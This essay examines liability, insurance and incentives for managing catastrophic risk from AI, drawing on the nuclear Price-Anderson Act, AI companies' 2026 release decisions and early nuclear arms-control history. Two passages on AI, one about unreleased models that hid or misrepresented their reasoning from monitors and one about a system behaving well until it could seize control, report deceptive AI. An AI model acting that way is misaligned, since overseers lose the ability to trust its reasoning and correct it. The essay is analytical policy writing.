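The company may also work on the wrong danger. A 1 percent chance of doing $100 billion of damage and a 1 percent chance of doing $10 trillion are equally bad for its finances, since either disaster would ruin it. If it can afford to prevent only one, it will choose whichever is cheaper to prevent. Its shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares, and managers whose pay depends on this year's growth may care even less about a remote disaster. The company may expect the government to rescue it if officials think the country can't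 do without it.

Liability can still cover very large accidents. BP paid more than $60 billion after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and stayed in business. Trout asked whether AI companies could pay $20 billion, which is about the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Based on figures from mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily have paid. OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to if their investors had remained confident in them, but many start-ups could not have.

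This surprised Trout, whose earlier work had treated companies' inability to pay full damages as the industry's main problem. Trout now doubts that Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash, and thinks the race for market share distorts their decisions more. That seems right for a $20 billion disaster, but none of these companies could pay for a $10 trillion one, which is 500 times as large.

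### How American law treats nuclear power

Congress faced a similar problem in the 1950s. Electricity companies didn't want to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers wouldn't cover the whole risk. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what the companies could owe for an accident. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, this cap helped attract private investment.

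The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains how the law works. Reactor owners take on all the liability for nuclear damage to the public, so victims don't have to work out whether a supplier was at fault. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must also give up most of its legal defences. The money comes in two layers:

- The owner buys $500 million of private insurance for each site.
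- If the damage is greater, the owners of all 95 large American reactors share the excess equally, up to $165.9 million per reactor, including a 5 percent surcharge.

The most the industry can owe for one accident is therefore

$0.5 billion + 95 × $0.1659 billion = about $16.3 billion.

Above that, Congress would decide whether anyone pays. The government can bring new reactors into the scheme until the end of 2065.

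So far no American accident has come near the second layer. Three Mile Island led to the largest payments, about $71 million. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. For a similar accident involving three reactors at one American site, liability would be capped at $47.8 billion, a little over half that amount.

Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares the industry part of the cost of the worst accidents. Sharing the cost also weakens an owner's incentive to prevent accidents, even when the damage is within the cap. If a company's only reactor did $16.3 billion of damage, the company would pay about $166 million, or 1 percent, and its insurers and the other reactor owners would pay the rest. Every reactor owes the same share of the second layer, so a well-run plant gets no discount. Without the Act, a careless company might have to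 hand over everything it owned, but its victims would be less sure of compensation.

The company would still lose its reactor. The clean-up at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, roughly fourteen times what the public received. Owners also have reason to watch one another, because the other owners would pay for most of a very bad accident. Congress introduced this shared liability in 1975, but Trout notes that the owners didn't create an effective body to police themselves until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

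INPO now works closely with a mutual insurer that the plant owners jointly own. Only INPO members can buy its policies, and INPO's inspections affect what they pay. Trout thinks this works because owners pay in advance, whereas under the shared layer they pay only after an accident. He may well be right, but the Three Mile Island accident had also frightened the owners and brought stricter regulation, so it is hard to say how much the insurance added. The Act deserves some credit for keeping insurers involved, but its liability cap gives nobody a reason to be careful.

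### Copying the nuclear law for AI

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposed a similar law for AI. Only the developer of an advanced system would be liable for an event that caused a catastrophic loss or easily could have, and victims wouldn't have to prove negligence. Its liability would be capped, and it would have to carry insurance.

Trout defends the cap by arguing that bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay. If the cap is well above that limit and insurance covers the difference, more money is at stake than before. Insurers would have their own money at risk, so they would inspect developers and pay for safety research. Trout also doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make companies more careful, and expects it would only make them do less.

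Another argument for insurance applies even to well-meaning companies. The developers who get ahead are likely to be those who most underestimate the danger, since the others have slowed down. An insurance premium is a certain cost that even these optimistic developers must pay now.

If commercial insurers stop at about $20 billion, they could cover only a tenth of a $200 billion cap. In 2025 Trout proposed requiring a few leading developers to insure only against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer like the nuclear industry's. Such an insurer couldn't pay for an extinction either, but Trout hopes that measures against lesser catastrophes would also make extinction less likely.

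*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) also warns that people may dispute what counts as an "AI incident". Inspectors can measure radiation from a damaged reactor, but if criminals used an AI system to help shut down a power grid, lawyers could argue for years about how much the system had helped.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, law professor Gabriel Weil starts from the judgment-proof problem, which is that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. Weil therefore wants courts to make companies pay for that risk before a catastrophe happens, by adding punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a company was running it.

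Suppose an AI system does $50 million of damage, and a court finds a 1 in 1,000 chance that the same failure would have become a $10 trillion disaster. The company would pay

$50 million + $10 trillion / 1,000 = $10.05 billion.

A company worth $100 billion can pay about $10 billion for such a failure. If there were a thousand of these failures for every disaster, the payments would add up to about $10 trillion, so the company would face the full expected cost of the risk it took.

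Courts would have trouble estimating the 1 in 1,000 chance, and American judges might not allow the award. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten times the compensation or more would seldom be constitutional, and here they would be 200 times the compensation. Weil admits that current law would have to change. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also concedes that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents without doing much about the large one. He would base the damages partly on how much preventing the small accidents also helps prevent the large one.

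Weil acknowledges in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that the plan can't work if no smaller accidents come before a disaster. The courts would have nothing to punish if an AI system behaved well until it could seize control. Weil adds that courts can't hold a company liable when its progress pushes its rivals into taking risks, because the rivals do the direct harm.

### What AI companies did in 2026

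In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public, because its abilities had increased so much. The main worry was hacking. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in important software. Anthropic gave access to partners such as Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their systems first. It offered them up to $100 million in free use and said it would charge for use beyond that. The programmer Simon Willison, who didn't get access, thought the danger was credible and the delay was a reasonable trade-off.

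About two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the restricted successor to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5's safeguards pass risky questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A manager at Anthropic said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at first, so some harmless requests would go to the weaker model too. Fable 5 cost twice as much as the company's previous top line of public models.

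This release was consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that it wanted to offer models of this class widely once it had better safeguards, and the company has kept the Mythos versions for vetted organisations. But the release shows that the restriction was mainly a delay. The safeguards allowed Anthropic to sell the model, so it had a commercial reason both to build them and to decide that they were good enough. Outside testers tried to defeat the safeguards before the release, but Anthropic itself decided whether they were good enough.

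The Chinese company Moonshot made a different kind of sacrifice in October, when it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro. It planned to publish the model's weights, the files that let anyone run and modify the model, which can't be recalled once people have downloaded them. So it removed material about cyberattacks from the training. In AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company says it didn't want to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with an open release.

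Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that a version trained with the material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released version solved 81 percent. A rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 percent. Moonshot's previous model had scored 33.3 percent, so the company gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement. It gave up little that most customers wanted, since the model came within a point of one of Anthropic's best models on a test of ordinary coding.

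Both companies therefore gave up something and deserve credit for it. But companies have unusually strong reasons to prevent hacking. The victims would include their own customers, such as banks and software companies, and the harm could begin within weeks. Governments were watching too. A week before Moonshot's announcement, China had proposed banning exports of some AI hacking tools, and in July the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned chips. Companies face much less pressure over dangers that are years away or that customers cannot see.

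In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) gave a less reassuring account from inside the companies, based on more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models, which had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. The companies monitor their models, but the sources said the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it.

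OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training. It added that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and pointed out that it had delayed the first stage of training a recent model to allow for more security.

The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are probably more willing than contented ones to talk to a reporter. The companies had built the models in question but not released them. A cautious company would also withhold a model, but it can still use an unreleased model to write code and speed up research, including research on the model's successor, without customers seeing its faults. The delay that Anthropic mentioned is better evidence of restraint than a decision not to sell, because it slowed development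 of the model itself. It is unclear how much the delay cost the company.

### Whether the warnings are self-serving

Some critics think companies profit from the warnings themselves. In May 2023, many AI researchers and executives signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published by the research group fast.ai, that the greatest dangers of technology have come from people who use it to gain wealth and power. They argued that the executives who signed were best placed to do this, and that the regulations those executives proposed would strengthen their position. In their view, the executives wanted to profit from bringing people fire and also to "be trusted as the firefighters".

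Lazar and colleagues also proposed a test of sincerity. If the executives thought that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once. They had not, so presumably they thought the danger was a long way off. In that case, Lazar and colleagues argued, more urgent harms should come first.

That test has become harder for the companies to pass, because many of their leaders now expect extremely powerful AI within a few years and are still building it. But building it doesn't show that they are lying, since they may expect a less careful rival to build it anyway. Trout thinks the leaders appear to believe what they say about the stakes. If they do, their sincerity is part of the danger, because anyone who thinks the winner of the race will decide humanity's fate has a very strong reason to try to win.

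Some of the warnings do not serve the people who give them. The employees who spoke to Mills described problems that could delay their employers' most valuable products, and many of these employees probably own shares in the companies. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Executives gain something when they describe their product as powerful enough to end the world, but they also invite governments to restrict it. A warning can also be true even if it benefits the person who gives it.

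The critics have a stronger case about remedies. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* suggests letting AI companies agree among themselves to slow down, which competition law normally forbids. The essay acknowledges that this would probably raise their profits and might make them dangerously powerful. Its author sincerely fears extinction, but a cynical executive would want the same policy. It helps to ask whom each proposal would burden most. A limit on the largest training runs would hurt the leading companies most, whereas a licence requiring $50 million of paperwork would hardly affect them and could keep a small competitor out.

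## The first attempts to control nuclear weapons, 1939 to 1949

British physicists also suspected their colleague Leo Szilard of trying to profit from his own warnings. He had patented the nuclear chain reaction after thinking of it in 1933, but he did so to gain some control over how people used the idea. He warned the British government that the chain reaction might lead to explosives "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs", and in 1936 he gave the patent to the Admiralty to keep it secret.

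Szilard realized unusually early that a bomb might be possible, but many physicists knew it by 1939. By 1945, several senior American officials expected an arms race unless somebody prevented one. The decade up to 1949 is therefore a fair test of whether people can control a danger that they see in time and largely agree about.

### An agreement not to publish

*Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Spencer Weart, reconstructs Szilard's campaign from letters and interviews. In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists in Britain, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. He predicted that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Leading British physicists did think it premature. Secrecy offended their idea of science, and they believed his chain reaction wouldn't work, which was true of the mechanisms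 he was then considering. In late 1938, after experiments on the metal indium came to nothing, even Szilard gave up. He recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

Within weeks Szilard learned that chemists in Germany had split uranium. He was now in New York, where he urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a remote possibility and Szilard by assuming that a chain reaction would happen and taking precautions.

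Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a team in Paris, to say that scientists might need to stop publishing and that he would cable if they decided to. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission experiments and didn't mention secrecy. The French now knew they had a competitor. No cable came, and in March 1939 Joliot's team published its discovery that splitting uranium releases neutrons, which a chain reaction requires.

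The Columbia group had found the same thing, and finished writing it up on the day German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, outvoted Fermi on whether to publish, and Fermi then asked the journal to hold the papers back. On 31 March Szilard and the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that physicists send papers to journals as usual, so that nobody lost credit for being first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the results privately.

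Two leading British physicists and a competing group in Washington promised their support. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr also agreed, although he doubted that either the bomb or the secrecy would work. But Joliot cabled back, "My opinion is to publish now."

Joliot believed in open science, but most of his reasons concerned what other people would do. He couldn't believe that every laboratory would keep an unprecedented promise that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. If somebody broke it, his team might lose both the credit and the money it needed to develop nuclear power. A mistaken press report had already credited Americans with the French discovery. He also thought private papers would leak to Germany and a bomb was many years away. Hitler alarmed the French team as much as he did Weisskopf, though. Weart thinks a message from Fermi or Bohr might have made the plan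 more believable.

On 22 April the French published an estimate that each fission released three or four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research.

Physicists managed secrecy better once the war had started. In February 1940 Szilard held back his own paper on reactors. He also suggested paying young physicists who gave up publishing, since they were losing a chance to make their names. The American government left the matter to the scientists, so in June 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin arranged, on his own initiative, for journals to send him papers on fission before printing them. By then France was collapsing, and people who would have refused six months earlier agreed to this.

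Two of the unpublished results looked especially important. Fermi's group had found that graphite absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it a good material for slowing them down in a reactor. German scientists measured this wrongly and relied instead on heavy water, which they never had enough of. The other was a theoretical paper by Louis Turner of Princeton on how to make the element now called plutonium.

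Weart thinks publishing the graphite measurement might have changed the course of the war. Ord (2022) gives a reason to doubt this in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement in a prominent American journal in 1940, and the Germans don't appear to have noticed. German physicists also thought of the plutonium bomb independently that July.

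Katja Grace examined Szilard's record in a long case study, whose conclusions appear in MIRI's *New report* (2015). She found that the patent neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military. The campaign against publishing was more effective and, on balance, probably slowed the German project. But that may have made little difference, because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons.

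### Building the bomb out of fear

Szilard also helped to start the American bomb project. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt that nuclear weapons might be feasible. Grace found that the warning led to a government committee but apparently didn't cause the project's later acceleration. Otto Frisch, whose calculations with Rudolf Peierls launched the British project, later said he hadn't kept quiet because the idea was fairly obvious and some German had probably had it too.

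Ord thinks this was a reasonable way to prevent Hitler from having the only bombs, even though signs of American work slightly accelerated the German project. The Germans never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known they would fail.

The Allies began work on the bomb out of fear that Germany would build one first. By the end of 1944 their investigators had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bombs, left the project for that reason. Hardly anyone followed him, even after Germany surrendered. By then the work no longer depended on fear of a German bomb. The project employed about 125,000 people, and its leaders wanted a weapon in time for the war against Japan.

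### What leaked from Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project put its main laboratory in the desert and told most workers only what they needed for their own jobs, but Soviet spies still got in. Ord reports one Soviet estimate that they delivered about 10,000 typed pages. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who came to Los Alamos with the British team, handed over a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb. A British official's private secretary had already sent Moscow a summary of Britain's research in September 1941, at about the time American scientists first saw it.

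Ord estimates that breakthroughs took roughly two months to two years to reach Moscow, and reports that the spying is often thought to have saved the Soviet programme one or two years. The Soviets also learned from the secrecy itself. Their scientists guessed that America was working on a bomb when prominent physicists' names disappeared from the journals. In August 1945 the American government published an official account of the project, then removed a sentence about a reactor problem from the second version. The Soviets compared the two versions and learned that the problem mattered.

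Soviet recruiters rarely offered physicists money, because appeals to the good of the world worked better. The Soviet Union was then an ally, and Theodore Hall, a spy at Los Alamos, later said he had feared an American monopoly. So some of the people who broke the secrecy also believed they were making the world safer. Ord concedes that the success of Soviet spying may have depended on unusual conditions, above all the large number of educated communists in the West, but he guesses that spying will remain very effective.

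### Bohr's appeal and the Franck Report

Bohr thought the United States and Britain should tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, because otherwise an arms race would follow. He made this case to Winston Churchill in May 1944 and to Roosevelt in August. In his memorandum for Roosevelt, he called for open exchange of information and a guarantee of common security, but he didn't explain how to check that countries were keeping their word.

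Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt and that Churchill then blocked the idea. But Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that Roosevelt avoided disagreeing with people to their faces, and that Bohr made little impression on him except as a possible security risk. The documents support them. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill signed a note that rejected telling the world about the bomb and called for inquiries into Bohr's activities.

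Ord is probably right that Bohr's plan would have done little harm, since Soviet spies had already reported the project. It is much less clear whether the plan would have prevented the arms race. Stalin might have trusted his allies more if they had told him about the project, or he might have taken the information and carried on building his own bomb.

In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard, sent the government what became known as the Franck Report. They argued that secrecy would protect America for only a few years, and that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and make other countries distrust any American proposal to control the bomb. They wanted the government to demonstrate the bomb first in an uninhabited place, in front of foreign observers.

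A panel of four senior physicists, including Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, reluctantly told the government that they could think of no demonstration likely to make Japan surrender. In July Szilard and 69 others signed a petition asking President Harry Truman to tell Japan the full terms of surrender and give it a chance to accept them before using the bomb, but the petition never reached him. James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state, had already told Szilard that the project had cost two billion dollars and that Congress would want to know what it had got for the money. His remark shows that he was considering the political consequences of leaving the bomb unused. This was one motive among several, and the wish to avoid an invasion was surely a stronger one.

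### An authority that would own the mines

In January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study international control. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he did this partly to keep atomic policy in his own department and away from Congress. The committee relied on a group of consultants under David Lilienthal, who had run a large public electricity company. Oppenheimer taught the others the physics and drafted much of the plan, which the group finished in March.

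Their starting point was that every bomb needs uranium or thorium, and that turning these into a weapon requires a few large and recognizable steps. They called three kinds of activity dangerous:

- mining and refining the raw materials
- producing enriched uranium or plutonium in quantity
- making weapons from them

Most research, medical uses and some kinds of power station counted as safe, and countries could keep those.

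*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* rejected the obvious plan, which was to let each country run its own plants, have them all promise not to build bombs, and send inspectors. For example, a reactor that a country runs for heat or power also produces plutonium, and the consultants thought no inspection could give "any reasonable security" that none would go into weapons. As long as countries competed in atomic energy, each would also want plants that it could quickly convert to making weapons, and would suspect its rivals of wanting the same. Inspectors who only policed other people's work would know less than the engineers they were inspecting.

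So they proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, that would own the mines and run all the dangerous plants itself. Any mine or plutonium plant outside its control would break the treaty merely by existing, and nobody would have to work out what its owner intended. In the same way, police can enforce a ban on private gunpowder more easily than a rule allowing it only for fireworks. The Authority would also do its own research, including on explosives, so that it would recognize new dangers.

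The consultants accepted that a government might one day seize the Authority's plants on its territory, so they wanted the plants spread among countries to limit the lead a seizure would give. This partly answers von Neumann's later objection that a ban rewards whoever breaks it.

The plan had weak points. It relied on "denatured" fuel to let countries run power stations. This fuel would be mixed with another isotope so that it could still produce power but wouldn't readily explode. The consultants admitted that a country with large plants could reverse the process, and other scientists soon criticized the idea as impractical. The consultants also left open when America would stop making bombs and whether the Authority would destroy the existing ones or keep them.

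### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's plan. He changed it to return mining and refining to private companies under the Authority's supervision. He insisted on swift and certain punishment for violators, and on removing the veto that let each of the five great powers block action by the UN Security Council. He also wanted the first step to be a survey of uranium resources, including those in the Soviet Union. The United States would give up its bombs last, once the Authority could ensure that nobody else could build one (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

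Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban and destroy nuclear weapons, and only then consider how to make sure everyone complied, according to OSTI's *international control*.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal, March 1946 | Baruch, June 1946 | Gromyko, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns them, and the mines too | The Authority controls them, but companies mine and refine | Countries keep them and promise to make no weapons |
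| Early steps | Countries share information in stages | Survey of uranium, including Soviet deposits | Destruction of all bombs within three months |
| Response to cheating | Early warning, and plants spread among countries | Punishment that no country can veto | Punishment under each country's own laws, with the veto kept |
| American bombs | Given up at the end, with no date | Given up at the end | Given up at the start |

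Baruch fought hardest to remove the Security Council veto over punishing violations, though removing it would probably have made very little difference. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, even by declaring war, without asking the Security Council. But Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto was vital, which left him little room to compromise.

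On 31 December ten of the twelve countries on the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council.

### Why the plan failed

Good evidence supports the explanation Hatz records, that the Soviets feared lasting American dominance. Wallace told Truman that the Soviets had only two cards to play, America's ignorance of their research and of their uranium, and that Baruch was asking them to show both before America decided whether to continue the game. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why America could keep making bombs through most of the process. Even under a completed treaty, American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb, while Soviet scientists would have had to stop their work before they learned how. A Soviet physicist who advised Gromyko expected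 the Authority to be American in practice.

But a fairer offer might have failed too. Historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe believe that Stalin was fully committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and was unlikely to accept any form of international control. According to Soviet documents in Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. He added that Stalin understood Truman wouldn't give up his either. This makes it hard to separate Stalin's own desire for a bomb from his expectation that America would keep its bombs.

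A third explanation is American secrecy and domestic politics. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said that the Soviets would need about twenty years to build a bomb. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries might catch up within four years. Groves won the argument largely because everyone assumed he knew secrets that his critics didn't. One such secret was an Anglo-American effort to buy up the world's good uranium ore, and he overestimated how much that would delay the Soviets.

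His forecast made an agreement look like a bigger sacrifice, because a government that expects a twenty-year monopoly would be giving up five times as many years of advantage as one that expects four. Carl Shulman has pointed out that the forecast should have looked doubtful even then, since Soviet GDP was about fourteen times the cost of the Manhattan Project.

News of Soviet spying in February 1946 made Americans even less willing to share anything. At the same time, Congress was debating whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy at home, and scientists put much of their effort into that debate instead. Secrecy also confused the military. In January 1946, planners drew up a war plan that required 196 atomic bombs, when the country had only a handful.

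Both proposals may also have been insincere. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the American administration had given up hope and was negotiating for propaganda, as were the Soviets. Baruch's team preferred no deal to further concessions because it expected America to stay ahead for decades. On 1 July, less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini in the Pacific. Lilienthal's consultants seem to have been sincere, but they no longer controlled the policy.

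Zaidi and Dafoe think that all of these causes contributed and that better policymaking alone would probably not have saved the plan. Their most persuasive reason is that inspectors thorough enough to reassure Washington would have found the Soviet atomic plants, and so shown the United States where to bomb. The Soviets had grounds to worry about this, since several American generals favoured attacking before the Soviet Union had a bomb, and even the pacifist philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted America to threaten war. The United States didn't attack, partly because the public was tired of war and partly because its planners didn't know where the targets were, an obstacle that an inspection treaty would have removed.

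Historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. The early effort to control nuclear weapons was also a single episode that might have gone differently. Zaidi and Dafoe mention one scholar's speculation that if Stalin had died in late 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

### The Soviet test

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima and sixteen years earlier than Groves had usually estimated. By then the United States had more than 100 atomic bombs. In January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, rather than taking the end of the American monopoly as a reason to try again for an agreement. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviets tested their own in 1955.

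Leaders on both sides knew that nuclear war would be terrible, but each feared facing the other's bomb without one of their own, so the more they feared the weapon, the more reason they had to build it. Nuclear war also did not yet threaten extinction. In 1945 Groves shocked a public hearing by casually saying that an atomic war would "only" cause 40 million American casualties. Stalin doesn't appear to have been very afraid of the bomb. The decade is therefore weak evidence about how leaders behave when they expect to die with everyone else, but better evidence about whether they will make sacrifices early, while a danger is still growing.

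Most American policymakers looked no more than about ten years ahead. An official who proposed sharing atomic information in 1946 could expect accusations of weakness that same week, while any benefit might be years away. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, made one of the most important early appeals for an agreement with the Soviets at a cabinet meeting in September 1945. It was his last day in the job, and Zaidi and Dafoe suspect that he found the appeal easier to make because it could no longer hurt his career.

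## Whether the absence of nuclear war since 1945 shows that incentives were enough

By the mid-1950s two hostile governments had hydrogen bombs, and many informed people expected them to fight, but they never did. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945, although dozens of leaders have had the power to do so. This is the best evidence for the view that self-interest can be trusted to control dangerous technology.

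### What went better than people feared

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than sixty years later only nine have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never admitted having them. South Africa secretly built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent Russia the warheads they had inherited from the Soviet Union. Sweden, South Korea, Taiwan and several other countries began work towards a bomb and stopped.

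The number of warheads has also fallen, from about 70,000 in 1986 to 12,187 in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) by SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm. SIPRI estimates that armed forces had about 9,745 of these available for use and had deployed 4,012 of them with missiles and aircraft.

Cuts on this scale do little to weaken a country's deterrent. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for most of the 1960s, wanted to be able to destroy about a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry even after a surprise attack. His officials calculated that 400 one-megaton warheads would destroy 76 percent of the industry and that 800 would destroy 77 percent. A country with many thousands of warheads can therefore scrap most of them and still threaten almost as much destruction. The United States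 and Russia did this after the Cold War, which saved money and left fewer weapons for anyone to steal, but each can still destroy the other. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads, nearly all American or Russian, remain on high alert.

### What countries got from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is part of the reason the weapons spread so slowly. Governments signed it in 1968, and it came into force in 1970. It recognises as nuclear powers the five countries that had exploded a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, those members may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and all members promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. Almost every country has joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never did,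 and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty together, during the Vietnam War, because both wanted fewer nuclear rivals. The Soviets especially wanted to keep the bomb away from West Germany. The treaty was just as valuable to many countries without nuclear weapons, because it gave them some assurance that their neighbours wouldn't build them. Argentina and Brazil, for example, faced a trust dilemma, since each had reason to want a bomb mainly if the other might get one. In 1991 they set up a joint agency that sends each country's inspectors to the other's nuclear plants. Others, such as West Germany and Japan, could do without a bomb because the United States had promised to defend them.

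The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that members keep the promise. A country declares how much nuclear material it has, and inspectors measure it, seal containers, install cameras and look for anything missing. They aim to detect the loss of about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or of highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, soon enough for other governments to respond. An honest country benefits too, because it can prove its honesty to worried neighbours.

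Audits work less well on undeclared plants. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme, and since 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency has asked countries to accept wider inspections. Catching a country that cheats doesn't necessarily stop it, either. In 1992 the agency's measurements showed that North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it admitted, and North Korea went on to build bombs.

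### Stopping others and disarming

Nuclear powers have worked hard to keep other states from getting the bomb. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on its protection, to abandon their nuclear weapons programmes. In 1977 the Soviet Union warned the United States, its main enemy, that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007.

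Nuclear powers have a much weaker interest in giving up their own weapons. A country that disarms bears the whole risk of facing its enemies without a deterrent, while the benefit of a slightly safer world goes mostly to others. South Africa disarmed when the Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola and the white government expected to lose power. Few other nuclear powers have been in that position, and the experiences of Ukraine and Libya have been discouraging. Ukraine gave up its inherited warheads in the 1990s in exchange for assurances about its borders, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine never had full control of the warheads, however, so keeping them might not have prevented the invasions. Libya abandoned its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its ruler.

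The slow spread of nuclear weapons is good evidence that powerful countries will act on a danger when other countries have to accept most of the restraint, but it is much weaker evidence that they will restrain themselves.

### Why nobody has attacked

The usual explanation for the absence of nuclear war is deterrence, which fits the argument that self-interest is enough. Since about the mid-1960s, submarines and hardened silos have kept the superpowers in a state of mutual assured destruction, so attacking would be suicidal. The two sides signed a treaty in 1972 to limit missile defences, because a country with good defences might hope to strike first and survive the retaliation. They armed each other's enemies for four decades but never fought a war against each other directly.

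Deterrence has not protected nuclear powers from every attack. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. SIPRI reports that in May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, after which both countries took steps to avoid escalation. A country that relies on deterrence hopes it will prevent strikes on its missile bases, though optimists can point out that neither India nor Pakistan used a nuclear weapon.

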